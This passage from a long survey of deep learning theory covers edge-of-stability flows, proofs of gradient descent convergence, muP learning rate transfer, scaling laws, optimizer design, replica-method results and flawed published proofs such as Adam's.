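Though still a conjecture, the expansion offers a new explanation for why the sharpness of a real network keeps fluctuating once a second direction becomes unstable. When only one direction is unstable, the fluctuations usually shrink over time, but when another becomes unstable, they grow again and persist. According to Berthier's equations, a steady oscillation along one line can hold down the sharpness in one direction but generally not in two, so the oscillation has to keep changing direction. It is still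 unclear why the fluctuations die down when only one direction is unstable. In Berthier's main example, they can shrink or grow, depending on one coefficient in the loss.

The derivation must also assume that the sharpness of the leading term stays at or below 2/η, but this can fail. If the two-weight example starts at x = 1 and y = 60, x shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁴ by the time y reaches 100. x is then too small to oscillate noticeably, so y keeps rising and must reach about 156 before x returns to its original size. When Berthier ran a similar example, the sharpness stayed above the limit for a long time, and the correction was then so strong that training diverged. Berthier's main example avoids this with a small extra slope across the valley, which keeps x away from zero. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some disturbance of this kind, such as noise or numerical error.

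It is also unclear how well the theory applies to real networks. In an example, a theorist can check that the error shrinks as ε gets smaller, but a real network's loss is fixed, so nobody can make its valley steeper to see whether the approximation improves. Many measurements suggest that the loss has steep valleys, though Berthier notes that explaining why is still largely an open problem.

### Rod flow and edge flow

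The central flow averages over the self-stabilization cycle, so it can't show the cycle itself. In early 2026 Eric Regis and Sinho Chewi proposed a more detailed model called rod flow. It treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod, whose midpoint drifts while its length and direction change smoothly.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, followed in June with a simpler model of the same kind. It has three equations:

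1. The midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing.
2. The direction of the swing turns towards the sharpest direction.
3. The size of the swing grows at a rate proportional to S − 2/η, so it shrinks when the sharpness is below the limit.

This model's equations make the sharpness settle near 2/η, whereas the central flow imposes that value. In its coarsest form, edge flow takes only about three times as much computation as gradient descent. Marion also pointed out that rod flow could not reproduce the start of self-stabilization.

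In November, Regis and Chewi's *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) traced this failure to "a subtle error" in their earlier model. They had assumed that the square of the displacement between successive positions changes smoothly. But each displacement is the sum of a steady drift and a swing that reverses at every step.

In one dimension, suppose the drift is 1. The squared displacement is roughly constant if the swing is 0.01, when it alternates between about 1.02 and 0.98, or if the swing is 100, when it alternates between about 10,200 and 9,800. But if the swing is 1, it alternates between 4 and 0. The assumption is reasonable well before the edge and well after it, but fails when drift and swing are about the same size, as they are when self-stabilization begins. The original model worked only if the simulation started after that point. The corrected version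 tracks the swing alone.

They derived it from a function that Elon Litman had introduced earlier in 2026, called the edge coupling. It takes two sets of weights, w and w′:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|² / 2η

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), a gradient descent step from w to w′. Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives a step from w′ back to w. Both equations hold only if gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between w and w′ forever.

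Rod flow moves the midpoint of the two points downhill on this function and their separation uphill. Replacing the loss in the function with its local quadratic approximation and capping the sharpness at 2/η gives the central flow. Regis and Chewi conclude that the central flow is rod flow averaged over the self-stabilization cycle. They checked this on a network with two unstable directions by measuring the difference between the two models' swings, where zero means identical and a value near one means very different. The difference fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 when they averaged rod flow over 250 steps.

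The corrected model also needed an artificial minimum size for its swings. In exact arithmetic, the swings shrink almost to nothing before training reaches the edge, as in the two-weight example. But in real training, the computer rounds each stored weight, which disturbs the swings by about 10⁻⁸, enough to start self-stabilization on time. A theory based on exact gradient descent would therefore get the timing wrong.

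Regis and Chewi extended both flows to Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size and averages recent gradients. At a common averaging setting, the sharpness, adjusted for these step sizes, hovers at 38/η. An earlier rod flow for Adam had failed at that setting. On two small networks, the new flows stayed 20 to 30 times closer to the real weights than the usual smooth approximation did, and on a third they stayed about six times closer.

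This is a substantial advance, because Adam is much closer to what engineers use than plain gradient descent is. But the largest of these networks had about 157,000 weights, and each trained on 5,000 photographs with the full batch at every step. In a longer run with gradient descent, the tracking error rose about tenfold when a second direction became unstable, then doubled when a third did. Regis and Chewi say they have not proved that either flow follows the real weights.

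### What theorists have proved

Mathematicians have proved that gradient descent can converge at the edge of stability, but only for restricted losses. Four results show what they have had to assume:

| Result | Losses covered | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023 | any loss that meets certain conditions | the self-stabilization mechanism, but no speed of convergence |
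| MacDonald and co-authors, 2025 | squared error with more weights than examples | the mechanism and the speed |
| Gan, 2026 | functions of the product of two weights | convergence and the final sharpness |
| Tarmoun and colleagues, 2026 | linear classifiers on symmetric, separable data | the mechanism and the speed |

The 2023 theorem is the most general and has much the same conclusion as the central flow. However, according to *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026), researchers have confirmed its conditions numerically for particular networks but have not proved them for any specific loss. Like the descent lemma, the theorem is correct but may not apply in a given case.

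Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, avoids this difficulty with a condition that anyone can check by differentiation. The loss has the form l(xy), where x and y are the only weights. At its minimum, the second, third and fourth derivatives of l must satisfy

3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ > 0

If the loss's third and fourth derivatives meet this condition, gradient descent converges even when it starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, as long as the learning rate η is small enough. The weights oscillate for a while and drift towards a flatter minimum. If the initial sharpness is far enough above 2/η, the final sharpness is just below it. For binary cross-entropy with a target probability of one half, the gap is 0.375η to leading order. At η = 0.02 the final sharpness should therefore be about 99.99, if that learning rate is small enough for the theorem to apply. Squared error doesn't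 meet the condition because its third and fourth derivatives are zero, but other proofs cover that case.

Tarmoun and colleagues study classification, where the loss often has no minimum. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, it can always lower its loss by making its weights larger. The researchers use the loss e^(−x)y² to show how training can become stable. Its curvature in the y direction is 2e^(−x), which falls as x grows. If this curvature starts above the stability limit of 2/η, y oscillates with growing amplitude, and the oscillations increase x until the curvature is below the limit. The oscillations then shrink, and eventually y approaches zero without changing sign.

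They prove explicit rates for logistic and cross-entropy losses, though only for symmetric data. They also find that, with large steps, the classifier eventually points in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, but some components that the early swings amplified can persist for as long as anyone is likely to train.

In these classification problems the curvature falls during training, so gradient descent leaves the edge permanently, whereas in neural networks the curvature tends to rise, which keeps bringing training back to the edge. The theorems for specific losses therefore prove that self-stabilization works, but only in problems that lack much of what makes network training difficult, while the flows describe real networks more closely but without proof.

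### A failed theory or a useful one?

Sceptics can reasonably describe this episode as a failure of rigorous theory. The classical convergence proofs are correct, but they don't explain why gradient descent trains neural networks. Researchers discovered the edge of stability through measurement, and the best current account of it relies on averages that nobody has justified.

A defender of theorems can reply that the lemma showed which quantity to measure. The threshold 2/η comes from the classical analysis, and the swings in real networks start to grow just where that analysis predicts. Without the analysis, an experimenter who saw the sharpness level off at 100 in one run and 200 in another might not have known why. The central flow, rod flow and edge flow all use the same threshold.

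The lemma is correct, as the defender says, but the sceptic is right to object to how people used it. A sufficient condition for success can explain success only if it holds. Because the lemma states its condition explicitly, anyone could have tested it by measuring the sharpness during training. But the lemma doesn't cover what happens once the condition fails. Working that out required an extra term in the Taylor series and experiments to confirm that the term mattered.

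Cohen and colleagues state that progressive sharpening remains unexplained, so the new theory has a large gap too. If the sharpness did not keep rising, training would stay below the stability limit and the descent lemma would be enough. The central flow is derived for a given loss function, without using the fact that the loss comes from a neural network, so it can't explain why descending that loss makes it sharper. In his lecture, Cohen calls progressive sharpening the signature property of deep learning, while he regards self-stabilization as something gradient descent does far more generally.

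The theory has also not yet produced a better training method. Cohen told an audience in May 2026 that a better method was not the immediate goal, because a lack of understanding currently holds back the design of new algorithms. Cohen expects practical gains eventually but would not predict whether they will take a month or several years.

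## Which theory practitioners use

The central flow has little effect on practice, and Simon and colleagues concede that theory in general plays a small role in the daily work of training networks. They also concede that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error. Supporters of the physics-style approach still argue that it gives engineers usable predictions, whereas theorems mostly don't. Their main evidence is the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021.

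μP addresses an expensive problem. Before training, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which they call hyperparameters. Finding good values takes many training runs, and nobody can afford that for the largest models. Engineers would rather find the values on a small model and copy them to a large one.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

With the usual scaling, copying the best learning rate from a narrow network to a much wider one fails. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which turned μP into a practical method, reports that the best learning rate fell roughly tenfold as width went from 256 to 8,192 in networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The widest network did very badly or failed to train at all at the narrowest network's best rate.

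The cause is easiest to see for Adam, the optimizer behind most language models. A neuron in a hidden layer of width n computes the total

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where the outputs h of the previous layer have a size of about 1.

1. The starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n. The terms partly cancel, so z is about 1 at any width.
2. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its size. Every weight therefore moves by about η per step, however large or small its gradient is.
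3. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the h it multiplies. On the same example, all n weight changes therefore push z in the same direction.
4. The total changes by about nη. To keep this change fixed as the network gets wider, η has to be proportional to 1/n.

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.001. Each step then changes z by about 0.26. At width 8,192, the same rate would change z by about 8, much more than the size of z itself, which is about 1. Because the width is 32 times larger, the rule divides the rate by 32, to about 0.00003, and each step again changes z by about 0.26.

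Other layers need different rules. A language model's first layer, the embedding, is a table with a list of n numbers for each token. The model looks up a list without adding anything across the width, so each number changes by about η at any width, and the embedding's learning rate should stay the same as the width grows. If an engineer cut the rate 32-fold for the whole network, the embeddings would learn 32 times too slowly. The output layer needs smaller starting weights than usual, because training moves the hidden neurons in directions that line up with the output weights, so the changes add up instead of cancelling.

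| Going from width 256 to 8,192 with Adam | Learning rate | Variance of starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | same | same |
| Hidden layers | 32 times smaller | 32 times smaller |
| Output layer | 32 times smaller | 1,024 times smaller |

The rules also depend on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the hidden layers keep the same learning rate at every width n, because the smaller output weights already make the hidden layers' gradients shrink as 1/n.

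### Transfer to large models

*Tensor Programs V* reports two large tests. One used BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights, then used μP to copy the best combination to BERT-large. The search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683 with the copied settings, compared with 1.731 with the published ones. Copying settings without μP made training diverge.

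They then trained a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, using settings tuned on a model with 40 million. The search for settings took 7 percent as much computation as the main run, and the result was comparable to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. The new model's validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a retrained model with the original settings, but the settings were not the only difference between these two runs. The retrained model handled word positions differently by mistake, and the researchers had switched the μP run to higher-precision arithmetic because it kept diverging.

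Some settings don't transfer. The right amount of dropout, for example, depends on the amount of data as well as model size. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) also notes that the width rules apply only at a fixed depth. *Don't be lazy* (2025) found that some earlier rules didn't transfer the learning rate to deeper networks, while others left some layers nearly lazy. It recommends a set of rules called CompleteP, which divides each layer's correction to the running total by the depth L. CompleteP improved computing efficiency by 12 to 34 percent over the best previous rules. Theory alone had not settled whether to divide by L or √L, and this improvement is a practical argument for L.

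Theorists have a similar rule for batch size, the number of examples used to compute each gradient. If an engineer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and halves the number of steps, plain gradient descent follows nearly the same path. Theorists explain this by modeling training on random batches as a random process in continuous time. For Adam, the same approach gives a square-root rule, so a batch 16 times larger needs a learning rate only 4 times higher.

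Companies that train the largest models rarely publish such settings, so it is hard to know how many use μP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes extensive use of μP in ordinary language models and experimental use in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists adaptations of μP to several other model designs and optimizers.

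Recent work has also made μP look less essential. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* cites evidence that μP helps mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calls the hope that the best learning rate will transfer "a heuristic without guarantees". It adds that standard scaling with a separate learning rate for each type of layer works at least as well in practice.

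### A heuristic and a theorem

μP doesn't fit the claim that physics-style theory is useful and theorems are not, because it has both kinds of support. The calculation for Adam above is a heuristic argument. It follows a single step and assumes that the terms line up.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) generalizes this argument using the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the most that it can stretch any vector. The paper shows with elementary algebra that features and their changes keep the right size if every weight matrix and every update to it has a spectral norm of about √(outputs/inputs). For a hidden layer with n inputs and n outputs, that is 1. An Adam update in which all n² entries have size η and line up has a spectral norm of nη, so the condition gives the 1/n rule again. *Extending μP* (2026) uses the same condition to derive rules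 for other optimizers.

Yang's Tensor Programs framework represents training as a long sequence of matrix products and simple functions of individual neurons. By its Master Theorem, averages over the neurons converge to definite numbers as the width grows. Yang and Hu used this framework to show that μP has a well-defined infinite-width limit in which every layer learns features. For Adam, though, *Tensor Programs V* derived and used the practical rule in 2022, before Yang and Etai Littwin extended the limit theory to that optimizer in 2023.

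Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) explain in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that real training violates the assumptions behind these results. The theory keeps the dataset and the number of steps fixed as the width n grows. In practice, larger models get more data, and a run has far more steps than a layer has neurons. The derivation also assumes that updates align fully with the features, but measured alignment starts low and never becomes complete. If the terms didn't align at all, their sum would grow as √n instead of n, and the right learning rate cut from width 256 to 8,192 would be less than 6-fold instead of 32-fold. The derivation therefore can't explain why a 32-fold cut works as well as it does.

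Kalra and Barkeshli also tested which of μP's rules matter. They started from a version of standard scaling that already cuts every layer's learning rate as 1/n. This version differed from μP in four ways, and they trained GPT-style models with all 16 combinations of those differences. Nearly all of the benefit came from not cutting the embedding's learning rate. With that one change, standard scaling transferred about as well as μP, and the training instabilities disappeared. The result supports the simple size calculation, which gives the right rate for the embedding. It also suggests that engineers can ignore much of the rest of μP.

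### Why transfer works at ordinary widths

*Tensor Programs V* raises the question of why the best learning rate settles at a smaller width than the loss does, which neither the calculation nor the theorems answer. The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but its loss must still be well above the large model's, or there would be no reason to train the large one.

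In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) found that sharpness also settles early. Under μP, networks of different widths had almost the same sharpness throughout most of training, often near the edge of stability at 2/η, but the gap between their losses grew faster than the 0.6 power of training time. Under neural tangent scaling, sharpness fell as networks got wider, and the best learning rate did not transfer. The same pattern held across depth, even when sharpness stayed below the edge.

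This correlation is an incomplete explanation. Gradient descent can hold the sharpness near 2/η for many different learning rates, so equal sharpness across widths doesn't show which rate is best. Noci and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may influence the best rate. They also proved that two-layer linear networks under μP behave like the earlier mean-field example, in which width affects only the random starting point.

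In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) worked out how quickly the best learning rate must converge as width n grows for transfer to be worthwhile. They assumed that the loss approaches its infinite-width value as n^(−α) and that the best learning rate approaches its limit as n^(−β). Near the best rate the loss is roughly quadratic, so a slightly wrong rate raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the error, or n^(−2β). They proved that, for a large enough computing budget, transfer beats tuning the large model directly if and only if β is greater than α/2. In their main language-model experiment α was about 0.52, so β had to be above 0.26.

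μP doesn't guarantee this. When they trained a two-layer network under μP to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside a ball, the best rate kept drifting with width, and transfer had no clear advantage. They suspect that the task is to blame, because a two-layer network needs an enormous number of neurons to do it well.

For language models, they propose that a few directions in each weight matrix determine the best learning rate. They split the loss reduction at every step among all the directions and ranked them by size. The top 60 accounted for most of the improvement and behaved almost identically at every width. The remaining directions accounted for most of the benefit of extra width, but their contribution depended only weakly on the learning rate. This would explain the puzzle, although the evidence is qualitative and the widest network was 2,048 wide.

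Hayou published the first proof of learning rate transfer in November 2025. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* covers linear networks of any depth trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared error, with the first and last layers frozen. After any number of steps, the loss is a polynomial in the learning rate. Hayou used the Master Theorem to prove that the polynomial's coefficients converge as the width grows, so the best learning rate converges too. Beyond the first step, the proof also assumes that the limiting loss has a single lowest point. With one training example of standard size and L trainable layers, the best learning rate for the first step tends to 1/L under μP and to zero under standard scaling.

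Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate converges fast enough as width grows. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, proved that it does in a linear network with one trainable layer, provided that the number of steps grows more slowly than √n, where n is the width. At width 8,192, √n is about 90. A run of 100,000 steps would need a width well above 10 billion to be in the range the theorem describes. Neither proof covers nonlinear networks or Adam, which engineers use, although Hayou also found transfer there in experiments.

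### Scaling laws

Engineers rely at least as much on neural scaling laws, which have no accepted derivation. They train several small models, fit a power law to the losses and extrapolate it to a model they haven't built. If the loss falls as the 0.05 power of computation, for example, ten times the computation lowers it by about 11 percent. A company can then decide whether the improvement is worth the cost.

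Scaling laws also help engineers divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. A common formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Engineers measure the other constants. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model gets less data. If α and β are equal, the loss is lowest when N and D both grow as the square root of the budget, so a hundred times more computation should pay for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times more data.

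The ratio of 20 tokens per weight, also used in the bounds for language models, comes from a 2022 estimate by Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, it gives a model with about 91 billion weights trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. Many companies now train smaller models on more data than this, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

Theorists have several explanations for why the loss follows a power law. One is that the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, which the network divides into pieces. Halving the width of each piece takes 2^d times as many pieces, so the exponent should be inversely proportional to d. Another is that a language model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. If the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k^1.5, the loss remaining after the model learns the first n skills is proportional to 1/√n.

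Both arguments can produce a power law, but each requires measuring something first, either the dimension of the data or the frequencies of the skills. It isn't obvious how to measure either for internet text. Simon and colleagues add that the exponents may depend on the network's design and the optimizer. They conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, though they see recent progress. Engineers must therefore repeat the fit when they substantially change the data or the design. They also have no error bound for the extrapolation, and the curve might bend at larger sizes without any sign of it in the small models.

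### Shampoo and Muon

Theorems have also had some practical use in the design of optimizers. Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, came from the theory of convex optimization, which studies losses where every local minimum is also a global minimum. An older method from that theory adjusts each step using a matrix that records how all the gradients vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that matrix would have a trillion entries. Shampoo replaces it with two smaller matrices, one for the rows of weights and one for the columns, with 2 million entries in total. Gupta, Koren and Singer proved that Shampoo converges on convex losses. The theory led to a good algorithm, but the proof can't explain why it works on neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

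Muon, which Keller Jordan and co-authors introduced in 2024, is closely related to Shampoo. Like any matrix, an averaged gradient is a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal. Shampoo does the same if it uses only the current gradient.

Another argument for Muon is that its update lowers the loss the most among all updates with the same spectral norm, as long as the loss is nearly linear over the step. If the gradient has three directions with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1, a Muon update with spectral norm 1 lowers the loss by 10 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1, while a gradient descent step with the same spectral norm lowers it by about 10.1. The advantage is larger when many directions have similar strengths. Jeremy Bernstein co-authored both Muon and the 2023 work on the spectral condition.

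This argument assumes that the spectral norm is the right way to limit a step, and it predicts an advantage for only one step. It also suggests that the learning rate should transfer well across widths, because Muon's updates have the same spectral norm at every width. When Ghosh and colleagues tested this on a small Llama-style model, the best rate shifted more with Muon than with Adam, and the best rate at width 128 was noticeably worse than the best one at large widths. With Muon, the loss reduction was spread over many directions, and the top ones were less stable across widths. The spectral argument explains the form of Muon's update, but at best it only partly explains how Muon behaves.

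### Is measurement enough?

A sceptic can argue that engineers mostly need measurements. They can find the best learning rate at several widths, fit a curve and extrapolate it, without a theory of infinite networks. Kalra and Barkeshli describe this as one of the two main approaches. They note that anyone with such a curve can rewrite the settings so that the best rate looks constant across widths, as it does under μP. Scaling laws are the sceptic's best example, because companies base very expensive decisions on them without knowing why they hold.

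Defenders of theory reply that engineers need it to decide what to measure. Someone who measured the effect of only one learning rate for the whole network might get a smooth curve and extrapolate it accurately without noticing that the embeddings were barely learning. In *Tensor Programs V*, a standard Transformer of width 8,192, even at its best learning rate, did worse than a μP one. Trying every combination of learning rates and starting weights for every type of layer would take far too many runs, and the size calculation removes most of them. Theory also helps engineers find mistakes. Under μP, a wider network should do at least as well as a narrower one throughout training, so if it does worse early in a run, that suggests a bug in the code.

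This reply is convincing for choosing what to vary, but less so for deciding how far to extrapolate. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer network learned an artificial task under μP, and the best learning rate changed abruptly at width 8,192. An engineer who had tested only narrower networks would have used the wrong learning rate for wider ones. The limit theorems would not have prevented this, because they don't establish how wide a network must be before its best learning rate stabilizes.

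## How derivations and proofs have fared when checked

Mathematicians and experimenters have now checked enough derivations and proofs to give some idea of how far to trust each. Some derivations and some proofs have held up, and others of both kinds have failed. Theorists sometimes wait decades to learn whether a derivation was right, while an engineer who extrapolates a learning rate to a wider network finds out within days whether it works.

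### The replica method

The best-tested derivations use the replica method, which physicists developed in the 1970s for disordered magnets. The binary perceptron shows why the method is needed. It is a single neuron with N weights, each +1 or −1, which must produce a positive total for each of M random patterns. Any choice of weights satisfies each pattern with probability 1/2, so the average number of solutions is 2^(N−M). For 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but a typical set of 900 patterns has no solution. The average is large because rare sets of patterns have an enormous number of solutions.

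Let Z be the number of solutions. Rare sets affect the average of log Z much less, so physicists calculate that instead, after softening the requirement slightly so that Z is never zero. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging a power is easier, and the two are related:

log Z = limit of (Zᵏ − 1)/k as k goes to zero

1. When k is a whole number, Zᵏ counts the ways to choose k copies, or replicas, of the neuron that all solve the same patterns. Theorists can average this count over the patterns.
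2. With many weights, the result depends only on how similar the copies are to one another. Theorists guess the pattern of similarities and obtain a formula containing k.
3. They then treat k as a continuous quantity and let it go to zero.

Step 3 is unjustified because a function's values at whole numbers don't determine its values in between. For example, sin(πk) is zero at every whole number k, so adding it to the average of Zᵏ would change nothing in steps 1 and 2, but it would change the final answer by π.

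The first serious failure came from step 2. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick applied the method to a magnet in which every pair of atoms has a random preference for pointing the same way or opposite ways. They assumed that all pairs of copies are equally similar. At zero temperature, this replica-symmetric solution has an entropy of about −0.16 per atom. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of arrangements available to the magnet, so a negative value is impossible because it implies fewer than one arrangement (about a ten-millionth for 100 atoms). Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed the problem themselves. They had also calculated a lowest energy of −0.80 per atom, while simulations gave about −0.76.

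Giorgio Parisi found a better guess in 1979, in which the copies form infinitely nested groups. This raises the entropy to zero and the energy to −0.763. Francesco Guerra proved in 2003 that Parisi's formula is a bound on the true answer, and Michel Talagrand published a proof in 2006 that it is exact. Both proofs reach the formula by other means, and neither justifies letting k go to zero. That step, the strangest in the derivation, was therefore harmless in this case, and the error came from the natural-looking assumption of symmetry.

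### The capacity of the binary perceptron

A negative entropy also helped physicists find the perceptron's capacity, the largest number of patterns per weight that it can satisfy. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida's symmetric calculation gave 4/π, or about 1.27, for binary weights. This is impossible, because the average number of solutions falls below 1 as soon as there are more patterns than weights. The equations have a solution all the way up to 4/π, according to *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025), so checking only that they can be solved would not reveal the error. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard instead took the capacity to be the point where the entropy reaches zero, which they predicted to be about 0.833.

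Proving this took 37 years. According to Huang's *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024), mathematicians had shown by the end of the 1990s only that the capacity stays a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value if a certain function of one variable is negative except at two points. Huang proved that it is at most the predicted value if a function of two variables is never positive. Plots supported both conditions, but nobody had proved either. Without such a condition, the best upper bound was 0.847.

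*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, July 2026) verified both conditions with interval arithmetic, which researchers also use to certify small networks. Huang's condition was harder to verify because it covers an infinite plane, and the function approaches zero from below far from the centre. Shmalo changed coordinates to fit the whole plane into a bounded region, which a computer could check cell by cell. The one point where the function equals zero needed a separate argument, since any rounding there would hide the sign. The capacity is now known to lie between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

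Shmalo also found that some constants printed in the preprint of Ding and Sun's proof fail when calculated rigorously. Slightly different constants work, so their conclusion still holds.

Mathematicians have since gone beyond the capacity and proved formulas for the average logarithm itself, at any number of patterns per weight. Chen and Mourrat (2026) list several recent proofs in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*. OpenAI released a formula of this kind for binary weights in September 2026. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, obtained the same expression with the cavity method, a physicists' alternative to replicas that calculates the effect of adding one more weight or pattern.

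Replica predictions about learning have held up, as have those about the capacity to memorize random patterns. Physicists had predicted how accurately anyone can recover a hidden signal from noisy weighted sums of its entries. In *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*, Reeves and Pfister (2019) explain that for years nobody knew whether the formulas were correct, and outline their own proof that they are. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier et al., 2017) goes further, with a theorem that gives the lowest error any learning method can reach when a neuron learns from examples labelled by another neuron with hidden weights. If the hidden weights are binary, this error drops abruptly to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight.

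These are favourable cases for the method. The learner uses an exact model of how the data were generated, which rules out the complicated groupings of copies that Parisi needed. The proofs don't cover a deep network trained by gradient descent on photographs.

### Spin glasses and information bottlenecks

In 2015, Anna Choromanska and co-authors used the theory of disordered magnets, or spin glasses, to explain why gradient descent seldom gets stuck. Their mistake was to analyze the wrong system, whereas the replica-symmetric calculation analyzed the right magnet but made a wrong assumption about its copies. They wrote a network's output as a sum over every path from an input to the output, where each path contributes its input times the weights along it. They then assumed that every path has its own independent random input, and that whether a path is active doesn't depend on that input.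 With a few more assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spin glass. Mathematicians had already proved that nearly all local minima of that energy lie in a narrow band just above the lowest one, so large networks should have few bad local minima.

The independence assumption fails badly. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 7.84 million paths to each output, and 10,000 of them share each input. Choromanska and co-authors acknowledged that their assumptions were unrealistic and asked others to remove them. The loss surfaces also differ. In 2018 two groups found that they could connect trained networks by curves along which the loss stays low, whereas high barriers separate the low minima of this type of spin glass. Large networks do seem to avoid bad minima, but the derivation is no longer good evidence for this.

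The information bottleneck account began with experiments by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, who in 2017 measured how much information each layer of a small network carried about its input. They reported that the layers first fit the labels and then discard information about the input. They attributed this compression to the noise from random batches and argued that the compression is why networks generalize.

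Andrew Saxe and co-authors tested these claims separately in 2018. Networks with ReLU mostly did not compress but still generalized. Networks trained on the full batch, without random noise, compressed as much as those trained with it. Deep linear networks, where the information can be calculated exactly, could generalize well without compressing.

The apparent compression came largely from the tanh function and the way of measuring. To estimate information, researchers sort a neuron's outputs into bins and see how evenly the outputs fill them. Suppose the input is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the neuron multiplies it by a weight, and the bins are 1/15 wide:

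| Weight | Information with tanh | Information with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 10 | 2.3 bits | 4.6 bits |

With a large weight, tanh pushes most outputs into the two outermost bins, so the estimated mutual information between input and output falls. The exact output still determines the input, so no information is lost. ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads its outputs over more bins. Weights usually grow during training, which is enough to explain why a "compression phase" appears with tanh but not with ReLU.

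Tishby's group replied that the ReLU measurements were inaccurate, and later studies with other estimators did find compression in some ReLU networks. The claim that compression causes generalization still fails, because the linear networks generalized without compression. Replacing the nonlinearity was the decisive test, since the original experiments had used only one kind.

### The convergence proof for Adam

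Some published proofs have also been wrong. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam in 2014 with a theorem that it converges on convex losses, and the algorithm became one of the most widely used in machine learning. Sashank Reddi and co-authors showed that the theorem is false by giving a counterexample in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019). They traced the error to a quantity that the proof wrongly assumes is never negative. In effect, the proof assumes that Adam's step sizes never grow.

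Adam divides each gradient g by the square root of a running average v, which it updates as follows:

new v = β × old v + (1 − β) × g²

Take a single weight x that must stay between −1 and 1, and let the gradients repeat the cycle 3, −1, −1. They add up to +1, so the loss is lowest at x = −1. AMSGrad, the corrected algorithm that Reddi and co-authors proposed, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. With β = 0.1, each cycle eventually looks like this, where η is the learning rate:

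| Gradient | v | Adam's step | AMSGrad's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05η | −1.05η |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76η | +0.35η |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97η | +0.35η |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68η | −0.35η |

Adam shrinks the one large gradient that points the right way. The effect of that gradient on the step size then fades almost at once, so Adam takes large steps the wrong way. It ends up at x = 1, the worst possible point, while AMSGrad moves towards −1.

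Tran and Le (2019) showed in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* that AMSGrad's own convergence proof is also flawed, because it treats settings that change from step to step as if they were equal. Adam's proof contains the same mistake. They gave another counterexample to this part of the proof, a new proof for AMSGrad and a further variant, AdamX. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, advises readers to get the general idea from the paper by Reddi and co-authors and the details from Tran and Le.

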